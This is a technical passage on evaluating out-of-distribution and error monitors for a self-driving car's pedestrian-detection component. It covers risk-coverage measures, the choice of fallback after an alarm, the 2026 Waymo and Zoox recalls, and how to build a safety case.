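Suppose the detector flags 80% of the foggy images and 5% of the ordinary ones. It then accepts 93,100 ordinary images and 400 foggy ones. If, within each group, its alarms are unrelated to whether the component is right, the accepted images contain 931 + 160 = 1,091 errors, or 1.17%.

However, the 400 missed images are unlikely to be a random sample of the fog images. They may show light fog, in which the component does fairly well. But if the detector uses the component's own features, their features may resemble those of an empty street, and the component may be wrong about them with high confidence. If the component is wrong on all 400, the error rate on accepted images is 1.42%.

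For the general formula, let $\pi$, $d$ and $f$ again be the share of OOD images in use, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Let $a$ and $b$ be the component's error rates on the in-distribution images and the OOD images that the detector accepts. The error rate on all accepted images is then

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)\,a + \pi(1-d)\,b}{(1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi(1-d)}$$

An OOD test measures only $d$ and $f$. The validation score equals $a$ only if the detector raises false alarms equally often on right and wrong answers, and it does not measure $b$. To measure $a$ and $b$, the team needs labelled images, both familiar and unfamiliar, and the component's answer to each.

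Lowering $a$ can help more than flagging more fog images. Suppose the 5% of ordinary images that the detector flags include half of the ordinary errors. The accepted images then contain 490 + 160 = 650 errors, fewer than with the perfect OOD detector. In an OOD test, the 490 flagged ordinary errors would count as false alarms because those images are in-distribution, so this detector would get the same score as the previous one.

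| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors removed | Errors left | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,780 | 1.78% |
| Random rejection | 6,500 | 116 | 1,664 | 1.78% |
| OOD detector, alarms unrelated to errors | 6,500 | 689 | 1,091 | 1.17% |
| Perfect OOD detector | 2,000 | 800 | 980 | 1.00% |
| OOD detector that also flags half of the ordinary errors | 6,500 | 1,130 | 650 | 0.70% |
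| Perfect error detector | 1,780 | 1,780 | 0 | 0% |

### Perfect detectors and real ones in 54 tests

Guérin and colleagues checked how much this matters for real networks. They paired each of three datasets of small images with nine OOD sets (three of new classes, three of changed appearance and three of adversarial attacks) and ran two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 tests. They used the labels showing which images were OOD to simulate a perfect OOD detector, then scored it as an error detector. Recall is the share of the network's errors that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are errors.

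For new classes, precision was always 1, because the network cannot classify them correctly. The median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. For attacks and changes of appearance, recall was even lower and precision fell considerably.

One of their changes was the brightening that reduced a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 55.2%. If half the test images are brightened, a perfect OOD detector rejects 88% of the errors, but 55% of the answers it discards are correct. If only 2% of the images were brightened, it would reject just 13% of the errors, because most errors would occur on ordinary images. Published recall figures from evenly mixed tests are therefore much too optimistic for a car that rarely encounters unfamiliar conditions.

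Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors and compared each pair across the 54 tests, once by how well they found OOD images and once by how well they found errors. The results differed. Outside-the-Box, a monitor based on ranges of neuron values, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. The benefit of ReAct, which clips large features, was also clearer in the error tests. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers used the one that gave the best F1 score, which no team could know in advance, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the monitors would rank at a fixed false-alarm rate.

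Judging a monitor by the errors it catches also gives developers a reason to leave out misclassified training images when they build it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and those images widened the ranges that the monitor treats as normal. Leaving out the misclassified images raised average recall slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, and average precision stayed at 0.68. Guérin and colleagues tried this only on Outside-the-Box.

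### Risk-coverage curves

A monitor can reduce the error rate on accepted images by accepting very few, so the team has to consider coverage and selective risk together. Coverage is the share of images the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the error rate on those images, $R_{\text{acc}}$ in the formula above. Moving the threshold changes both, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. For the pedestrian component, random rejection gives a flat line at 1.78%. A monitor is useful to the extent that its curve lies below that line.

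Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, used a curve of risk against coverage, the fraction of pixels accepted, to check requirements on a segmentation network for street scenes. He scored each pixel by Mahalanobis distance and defined risk as one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions. With every pixel accepted, the risk was about 0.12. Meeting a requirement of 95% overlap, or a risk of 0.05, reduced coverage to 0.62. No threshold could meet a requirement of 98%, so he would have had to change the requirement, train the network further or narrow the ODD. He computed the curve on the training images, so it would probably be worse on new streets.

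Henriksson also found a flaw in one of his earlier measures. It counted how many images each network had to reject, once outliers were mixed in, to regain its own accuracy on ordinary images. This penalised better networks, which had a higher accuracy to regain. A fixed target avoids this problem, so the pedestrian team should measure coverage at the same error rate, say 0.5%, for every component it tests.

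*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) recommends comparing monitors by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so it also reflects how often the component is wrong. This matters because some monitors require retraining the component, which can create errors that are easy to detect. Suppose a component errs on 1% of images and its monitor catches half of those errors, so 0.5% of images have an undetected error. If a second monitor requires retraining that raises the error rate to 3%, and it catches 80% of the errors, then 0.6% of images have an undetected error, even though the second monitor catches a much larger share of errors.

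Jaeger and colleagues compared monitors from several research fields on six image datasets, with new subclasses, corrupted images and entirely new classes. No published method they tested beat MSP or its dropout version across the whole range. Methods from OOD research ranked first mainly when the new classes were very different from the known ones. On one dataset of small photographs, Mahalanobis had a better (lower) AURC than MSP when the new classes came from a different collection (0.185 against 0.208), but a worse one on corrupted images of known classes (0.016 against 0.010). The study predates many current detectors, but it shows why a good result on new classes can't replace a test on fog.

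It also found that when a network is very confident about an image, the computer rounds the softmax probability to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank such images. For one network, MSP's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit and 0.69 with 16-bit. With two classes and 16-bit numbers, this rounding begins when the logits differ by about 8. If the car's computer uses 16-bit numbers, the team should score the difference between the logits directly and test the monitor on that computer.

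Two years later, several of the same researchers showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. In a ranking of 10,000 images from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle. They replaced selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of undetected errors by the number of all images instead of only the accepted ones. In the area under the resulting curve, an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The change altered the ranking of monitors on five of six datasets.

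Both areas average over thresholds that the car will never use, such as one that rejects 90% of images. To approve a particular monitor, the team needs the risk and coverage at the chosen threshold. In the running example, the detector that catches 80% of fog has a selective risk of 1.17% and a generalised risk of 1.09%. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers the car accepts, while generalised risk is better for estimating how many undetected errors occur in an hour of driving.

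### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

If every error is equally bad, safety gain and availability cost, introduced with the alarm threshold, can be measured as shares of all images. Safety gain is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer, so safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate. Availability cost is the share on which the component is right and the monitor rejects its answer. The same detector has a safety gain of 0.69%, a residual hazard of 1.09% and an availability cost of 5.81%.

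Errors are seldom equally bad, though. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 30 speed limit is worse than mistaking a 30 limit for a 20. Their general definitions therefore measure the consequences for the whole system, giving each of its states a safety score and a mission score. Safety gain is how much the monitor improves the total safety score, residual hazard is how far that score still falls short of a system with perfect perception, and availability cost is how much the monitor lowers the mission score.

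They showed how much this matters with a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. In 53 runs of 220 frames each, someone stepped out from between parked cars while the software added disturbances such as smoke, sun flare or noise to the images. The monitor checked the contrast and looked for boxes that appeared suddenly.

| What the evaluation counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
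|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a false alarm near the start lost nearly all of that run's driving time. If each frame had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, a typical run would end after about 15 frames. Accidents occurred in eight runs, about 15% of the total, so the monitor prevented about four, and "half" is a very rough estimate. The loss of driving time is more certain, though a less drastic response to an alarm would reduce it.

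A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another test, Guerin and colleagues used a monitor to check possible emergency landing sites for a drone. The safety gain was 0.805 when they counted the unsafe sites it correctly rejected, but only 0.108 when they compared the sites the drone finally chose, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good site when no other was available. For the pedestrian component, the equivalent would be braking hard when the road ahead is empty and a lorry is behind.

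### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the simple per-image versions of these measures to compare three kinds of monitor on their runway detector. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor checked four image properties such as brightness. The model-scope monitor checked for signs of runway detector errors by comparing the detector's internal values for each box it drew with ranges recorded from correct detections in training.

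The runway detector counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the other three.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images with an error | Error rate on accepted images |
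|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would find errors in about 20% of the images it rejected. The ODD and OOD monitors did so little better than this that chance could explain the difference. Only the model-scope monitor clearly picked out errors, although all three had similar safety gains. With all three in use, the system rejected 41% of the images, and the error rate on the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

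The combined gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images independently at random, each catching the same number of errors as in the table, would have a combined gain of about 10.2%, slightly more than the 9.7% observed.

The second experiment, on artificially altered images, is much better evidence that the monitors do different jobs. Here are the results for five of its fifteen settings, again converted to percentages.

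| Alteration | Runway detector wrong | OOD monitor: images rejected / errors caught | Model-scope monitor: images rejected / errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 40% / 37% | 13% / 21% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% / 96% | 17% / 27% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 22% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% / 16% | 17% / 16% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

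Within each row, the OOD monitor rejected about the same percentage of errors as of all images, so it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. It was useful because it detected most of the altered conditions and rejected nearly everything in the worst of them. In heavy fog, it also discarded correct answers on 67% of all images.

On noisy images, the model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors while rejecting 13% of the images. One likely reason is that it examines the boxes the runway detector draws, so it can't check an image where the detector draws none. On a landing approach, a simple rule could cover this case by treating every empty result as an error, since every test image contained a runway. The same rule wouldn't work for the pedestrian component, because most streets have nobody in the way.

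Dario and colleagues recommend applying the OOD monitor first and then the model-scope monitor to the remaining images, an order the two tables support. They also conclude that all these monitors still reject too many correct answers for a safety-critical system.

### Test inputs that played no part in tuning

An OOD monitor that detects one type of blur may miss another. At medium strength, the monitor rejected every image with defocus blur but only 19% of those with frosted blur, about the same share as it rejected of unaltered images. Yet the runway detector's error rate had nearly doubled on the frosted images. A team that had tested only defocus blur could easily have reported that its monitor detects blur in general.

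A monitor responds to particular properties of the image or its features, and a new kind of input may leave those properties unchanged. Tuning makes this worse by favouring the properties that separate the examples used for tuning. In Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, discussed earlier, the best detector for OOD inputs on one side of the training data can be nearly useless for inputs on the other. Dang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect comparable results against a threat that was unknown during tuning, and that this casts doubt on earlier published evaluations that assumed the threat was known.

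Randomly splitting the images into training and test sets doesn't test how a monitor would handle a kind of bad input it has never seen. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), a preprint, trains a monitor to compare an image with a version rebuilt from the classifier's features. Its examples of bad inputs include handwritten digits, clothing, textures, altered photographs and adversarial attacks. The preprint divides every dataset into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, so the monitor had apparently seen each kind of bad input before the test. Good results then show only that it recognises new examples of the kinds it was trained on, such as textures.

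The pedestrian team should therefore hold back whole kinds of input, as it did when it tuned on mud and fog and tested on snow and deer. An image counts as tuning data if it influenced any choice, including which detector to keep, which layer to read and where to set the threshold. Fog images made with the same software should all be used for tuning or all be held back, even if they show different streets, and the same applies to deer photographs from the same collection.

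With six kinds available, the team can tune the detector on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat this for each kind. Reporting the worst result as well as the average shows how unevenly the detector performs. But if the team changes the detector after seeing these results, all six kinds have become tuning data. Another group should therefore collect a few more kinds and keep them secret until the detector is frozen, much as the developers keep a final test set for the component.

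Even a clean test supports only a modest claim about kinds of input it did not include. Ten thousand snow images can give a quite precise detection rate for that sort of snow, but they still cover only one kind of input. If the monitor passes on all ten secret kinds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of other kinds it would fail on is still 26%. That bound assumes the ten are a random sample of all the kinds the car will meet, and nobody can draw such a sample.

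Adversarial attacks, which deliberately alter an image to cause a mistake, need a separate test. Tests like those of Guérin and colleagues use standard attacks on the classifier. Catching these gives little assurance, because someone who knows about the monitor could design an attack that fools both the classifier and the monitor. Attacks also have no natural frequency to put into the formula for $R_{\text{acc}}$. The team should treat them as a security question, ask who could alter the camera's view or its data, and report the results separately from those for fog and deer.

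### Whether to judge monitors only by errors

Guérin and colleagues would stop scoring monitors on OOD detection. The component's errors are clearly defined, whereas there is no exact brightness at which an image becomes OOD. Errors are also easy to compute from a labelled test set, and they are what the monitor is supposed to stop. Jaeger and colleagues add that the usual OOD test rewards a monitor for accepting familiar images that the component gets wrong. This is a serious fault because, in the pedestrian example, those images contain 980 of the 1,780 errors.

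But an error test covers only the conditions in its images. The model-scope monitor was clearly the best of the three on the unaltered runway images, and a test using only those images would have missed its failure in noise. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images when testing for errors, which they say researchers rarely do. This answers part of the objection, since the team can keep the fog and snow images and score the monitor by how well it detects the component's mistakes on them.

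This test is less useful when the component can be right without seeing anything. Suppose mud covers the lens and the component outputs "no pedestrian" for every image. If one image in twenty contains a pedestrian, the component is right 95% of the time. When a detector flags 1,000 of these images, the test counts 50 caught errors in its favor and 950 rejected correct answers against it. Weighting the errors helps somewhat. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy is often a poor measure when classes are unbalanced, and defines selective risk for any measure of loss. The team could count a missed pedestrian as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which would make the score better reflect the danger of the muddy images.

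Weighting the component's errors can't help with the deer, because "no pedestrian" is correct even though the car may hit the animal. A test based on those errors would penalise a detector for raising the alarm that could prevent the collision. The fault lies in the component's narrow task, but the car still needs the alarm.

There is also disagreement about whether the detector should reject the 1,200 foggy images that the component gets right. On an error test, rejecting them is a loss with no benefit. Dario and colleagues accept that loss as a precaution, arguing that such conditions are rare. Their view is reasonable while nobody has measured the component in fog. Once the team has enough labelled fog images to know the error rate, it can decide whether the component is good enough in fog and, if it is, stop counting those alarms as successes.

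The pedestrian team should mainly measure the component's errors, because an OOD score alone can't show whether the accepted answers are any safer. It should report selective risk, coverage and the share of missed pedestrians for each kind of input, including kinds held back from tuning. Before the test, it should also write a short list of inputs that must raise an alarm whatever the component answers, such as a covered lens or a large unknown object in the car's path. For those inputs, the detection rate from an ordinary OOD test is the right measure.

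## Deciding what the system does after an alarm

An alarm makes the car safer only if the planner then does something other than act on the component's answer. The planner can ignore that one answer, rely on another sensor, slow down, hand over to a person, or stop. The designers have to provide in advance what each of these fallbacks requires.

| Fallback | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
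| Ignore one answer | A recent answer that is still usable | The alarm continues for many frames |
| Rely on another sensor | A sensor without the camera's problem | The other sensor can't tell a person from a signpost |
| Slow down | Enough distance for the lower speed to help | The obstacle is already close |
| Hand over to a person | Someone alert, with several seconds to react | Nobody is in the driving seat |
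| Stop | Working brakes and a reasonable place to stop | Traffic is close behind, or the car blocks a fire engine |

With a yes-or-no component, the team has to define what it means to ignore a flagged answer. If the planner replaces every flagged answer with "no", the detector can make the car more dangerous, because a flagged "yes" would otherwise have triggered the brakes. It is safer to keep responding to a flagged "yes" and to treat a flagged "no" as "unknown". The planner can use the last unflagged answer for a few frames, but mud on the lens needs a stronger response because the alarm won't clear.

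A second sensor helps most when the camera is faulty. Ferreira and colleagues say that backup sensors can't handle semantic shifts, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes when the training images show only summer. This is true if the backup has to recognise the object, but a lidar can measure that something stands 20 metres ahead without identifying it, which may be enough reason to brake. For new classes, Ferreira and colleagues advise choosing a fallback that doesn't depend on a better answer from the component.

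### The time available

If a car travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to start braking and then slows at a constant rate $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Of the 23 metres that the car needs to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, the half-second delay takes up 6.9 and braking at 6 m/s² takes up 16.1. The half second has to cover everything between the light reaching the camera and the brakes gripping. It might divide like this:

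| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The camera records and sends a frame | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| The component and OOD detector process it | 60 ms | 0.8 m |
| The monitor waits for three frames to confirm the alarm | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| The planner chooses a fallback | 60 ms | 0.8 m |
| The brakes build up force | 250 ms | 3.5 m |

A small overrun matters more than it may seem, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. If the obstacle is exactly 23 metres away, a car that starts braking a tenth of a second late hits it at about 15 km/h, and one that starts half a second late hits it at about 33 km/h.

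Slowing down early gives the car more time and shortens its stopping distance, from 23 metres at 50 km/h to 10 metres at 30 km/h. But braking gently between those speeds, at 2 m/s², takes 2.8 seconds and 31 metres, so it works well for fog ahead but is too slow for a crate 20 metres away.

The team can also calculate a safe speed from the distance $d$ at which the component still works:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

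If fog reduces that distance to 15 metres, the car should drive no faster than 39 km/h on a dry road, or 33 km/h on a wet road, where it brakes at 4 m/s². The team can use this formula only if it has measured the component's performance in fog at different distances.

A person usually needs more time to respond to an alarm than the car has. If a distracted driver takes five seconds to look up, understand the scene and act, the car travels 69 metres at 50 km/h, three times its stopping distance. The car therefore has to start slowing while it waits for a response. In a driverless taxi, a remote operator can help decide what to do once the car has stopped, but can't be relied on to prevent a collision a second away.

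### Hazards of needless stopping

Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² when the road ahead is empty, while another car follows one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 32 km/h. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s² and the second driver reacts as before, the gap stays above about 10 metres. But the gentle stop takes 55 metres, including the half-second delay, so it works only for distant obstacles.

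A stationary car can also be a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a failed train stopping as an example of a safe failure. Railway signals keep other trains away from it, but nothing equivalent protects a car that stops in a motorway lane or a tunnel.

The problem grows when many cars run the same software. Robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, told the same outlet it provides over half a million trips a week. One needless stop per 10,000 trips would mean at least 50 such stops a week, and fog or a power cut could cause many at once on the same streets.

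The pedestrian team should therefore set different thresholds for different responses. A moderately unusual image could make the car ease off the accelerator, which is tolerable if the image turns out to be harmless. A persistent alarm could make the car stop gently at the roadside. Hard braking should usually require evidence of an obstacle within stopping distance, such as a positive output from the component or a lidar measurement.

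### A simpler controller as a guard

In a takeover design, often called a simplex architecture, a complex controller drives the car and a simpler one can take over. Engineers thoroughly verify both the simpler controller and the logic that switches to it. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still keep the car safe.

For the pedestrian car, the simpler controller might do nothing except brake in a straight line. Ten times a second, the switching logic checks whether the car could still stop if it followed the planner for another tenth of a second. With $D$ as the distance to the nearest obstacle, it leaves the planner in control only if

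$$v(t + 0.1) + \frac{v^2}{2a} < D$$

if the planner won't increase the speed during that tenth of a second. At 50 km/h, this requires 24.4 clear metres. Engineers can check such a rule for every permitted speed, which they can't do for a large neural network.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour such designs because they don't think anyone currently understands learned components well enough to assure them directly. They argue that suitable guards can give the whole system strong assurance even if engineers assume little about its learned parts.

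The formula is simple, but $D$ is hard to obtain because it requires deciding which objects count as obstacles. A lidar can measure the distance to a drifting plastic bag or a child, but the car should respond differently to each. If the guard uses a neural network to distinguish them, it may fail on the same inputs as the component it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and say that it is difficult to build guards for a self-driving car without learned perception.

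Suppose the component and a learned guard each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in clear air and 40% in fog, and 2% of pedestrians appear in fog. Each then misses about 0.9% overall. Because fog affects both, they both miss the same pedestrian in about one case in 310, even if their mistakes are independent within each kind of weather. That is about 40 times the rate of one in 12,000 that would result if their mistakes were independent overall.

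Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using diverse guards and narrowly defined operating conditions, which they call micro-ODDs. They also suggest layering the guards, with a simpler or different system guarding each learned guard and conventionally engineered guards at the end. The pedestrian team could let a learned guard handle most cases and add a final check that brakes for any solid lidar return within stopping distance. This check would cause needless stops for plastic bags, so it works better at low speed, where stopping distances are short and the stops are less dangerous.

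### SMIRK and fallback-safe control

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system in which an OOD alarm prevents braking. When a radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the image passes the autoencoder's check.

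This choice is reasonable for a driver-assistance system, because the driver is responsible for braking and the system mainly has to avoid braking unnecessarily. In a driverless car, the same rule would keep the car driving whenever an unfamiliar image showed a pedestrian. The right default after an alarm therefore depends on who or what is in control. Borg and colleagues produced a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component under very restricted operating conditions, but a simulation can't establish how often the system would fail on real roads.

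In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022), Sinha, Sharma and colleagues argue that engineers should consider how well the whole robot copes with OOD conditions, not only how the learned model performs by itself. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone apply this idea to control in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). They use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. Their controller uses learned perception to pursue its goal, but always keeps available a fallback plan that doesn't need that perception. A monitor detects when perception errors exceed what the controller can tolerate. It is calibrated with conformal prediction, which also produces the p-values used earlier for alarm thresholds.

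In a simulated test of the design on an aircraft taxiing in new conditions, certifying the system's safety required orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining the perception network would have. For the car in the pedestrian example, the main lesson is to plan the fallback before the alarm. If the car drives too fast to stop within the stretch of road it last saw clearly, even a perfect detector may raise the alarm too late.

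### Waymo and flooded roads

Three 2026 recalls of Waymo and Zoox driverless taxis show that the chain from sensing to action can fail in very different ways. In their reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), both companies left the cause field blank, and neither described the inputs as unlike its training data. The filings therefore give no grounds for calling any of these failures out-of-distribution.

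On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The system had already detected the hazard but responded too weakly, so a better detector would not have helped at this step.

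Slowing makes sense when the water might be a shallow puddle, but the planner also needs a point at which it starts a stop if the doubt remains. That point is 49 metres before the water for a car travelling at 64 km/h, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². It is about 14 metres before the water if the car has already slowed to 32 km/h. The filing gives neither the reduced speed nor the distance at which the car detected the flood, so it isn't clear how much room the car had.

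Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day that in effect narrowed the ODD. It tightened its weather rules and changed its maps to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. These restrictions reduce how often the cars meet floods but don't help a car that meets one anyway. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. It also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

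### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles over construction zones involved both failures to recognise hazards and errors in prioritising them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said that in these cases the system had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

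These explanations need different fixes. If the software doesn't recognise the cones, an OOD detector might help if the cones look unfamiliar, but a network can also miss a familiar cone. If the software recognises the cones and still drives between them to avoid something else, the developers have to change the planner. Waymo's update addressed both explanations and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had it by 29 June.

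*A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (2026), by the automated-vehicle safety specialist Koopman, questioned how Waymo validates its rapid fixes. Two events added to this concern. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both service and testing. The DMV confirmed the date in a statement quoted by CBS News on 17 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, gave the dates of the two incidents in an Associated Press report carried by The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo must show that its corrections work before the DMV will lift the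 restriction. The company said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo stopped freeway operations across the United States and filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The remedy was still in development. The June update had evidently not solved the whole problem, though it is unclear from the reports whether recognition or planning failed this time.

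### Zoox and heavy smoke

On 20 June, an unoccupied Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. No cones closed off the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. It reversed, guided by a remote operator, and firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events, but recalled its software on 105 vehicles.

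Zoox described the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The car braked only after it had entered the scene, and the filing doesn't explain what triggered the braking. The remote operator helped the car leave but had not prevented it from entering. Stopping also left the car where it could obstruct firefighters, which Zoox listed as a risk.

Smoke is not a clear case of an OOD input here, because Zoox said its update improved an existing ability to detect heavy smoke, so its developers had already considered the condition. The training data may have contained too little smoke, or the software may have failed on smoke like that in the data. The update reached all the affected cars in use on public roads on 15 July. Zoox also strengthened its measures for routing cars away from active fires.

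### When to resume driving

The team also needs a rule for when a fallback ends. If the car speeds up after every unflagged frame, an alarm that flickers on and off will make it brake and accelerate repeatedly. The team could require five seconds without an alarm before the car resumes its normal speed, but time alone isn't always enough. If the monitor flags a person behind a mattress and a parked van then hides both, the next images will look familiar even though the person is still there.

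Waymo's other recall of 19 November involved a related problem. Reuters reported a collision in which a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car that has stopped for an officer should stay stopped until it has a signal to proceed or other good evidence that the way is clear, even if it loses sight of the officer.

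## Making the safety case and keeping it valid in service

To approve the pedestrian car, an assessor needs a safety case, which is an argument from documented evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For this car, the argument must connect the test scores, the detector and the fallback. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case as the most widely used way of deciding whether a system is safe enough. They add that it must show that the system will stay safe in use, since the surroundings keep changing after approval.

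### Four claims about the pedestrian car

The engineers start from a hazard posed by the whole system, such as hitting a pedestrian, and work out how the component could contribute to it. From this they derive limits for the component, such as the share of pedestrians it may miss within stopping distance. The safety case must then support four claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it in service |
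|---|---|---|
| The error rate on familiar images is within the limit | A final test on separate drives, with an interval | Labelled random drives show more errors |
| The data represent the ODD | Collection records and results for each condition | Cars often meet a condition with few test images |
| OOD inputs are rare enough, or the detector catches enough of them | Encounter counts and tests on held-back kinds of input | Reviewers find unfamiliar objects that raised no alarm |
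| The fallback works in time without creating a worse danger | Track tests and timing on the car's own computer | A car brakes late, or another vehicle hits a stopped one |

The team can sometimes support a weak claim by changing the system. If the data include few dusk scenes, the team can restrict the car to full daylight, but it must then show that the car detects dusk early enough to stop in a suitable place.

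Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify the component, using a dataset the developers couldn't see during training. If the component fails, the developers may collect more data or revise its requirements. An assessor should look closely at any requirement that changed after a failed test, because almost any component can pass if the team relaxes its requirements.

### Estimating what the detector will miss

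The claim about OOD inputs is the hardest to support. Let $\lambda_k$ be the hourly rate of encounters with OOD inputs of kind $k$ in which acting on the component's answer would be dangerous. This includes the deer, for which "no pedestrian" is correct. Let $m_k$ be the share of these encounters that the detector misses, and $g_k$ the share of its alarms after which the fallback fails. The hourly rate of unprotected encounters is then

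$$H = \sum_k \lambda_k\,[\,m_k + (1-m_k)\,g_k\,]$$

Suppose a test fleet with safety drivers covers 10,000 hours, and reviewers find 88 such encounters in the recordings: 50 with fog, 10 with mud on the lens, 20 with a large unknown object, and 8 others, each of a different kind. The calculation below uses invented values for the detector and the fallback.

| Kind of input | Encounters per 1,000 hours | Missed by the detector | Fallback fails after an alarm | Unprotected per 1,000 hours |
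|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Mud on the lens | 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Large unknown object | 2 | 30% | 10% | 0.74 |
| Kinds not seen so far | About 0.8 | Unknown | Unknown | Up to about 0.8 |

The 0.8 in the bottom row comes from the Good–Turing method, which estimates how much a sample has left out. It estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind as roughly the share of encounters so far whose kind has occurred exactly once. Here that share is 8 out of 88, or about 9%. Multiplying it by 8.8 encounters per 1,000 hours gives 0.8 encounters of a new kind per 1,000 hours.

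This estimate rests on only eight single encounters, so by chance alone the true value could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 1.6. The estimate also depends on how the reviewers sort the encounters. If they put all eight under "other objects", no kind has occurred exactly once and the estimate drops to zero, even though the road hasn't changed. The team should therefore write down its list of kinds before anyone reviews the recordings.

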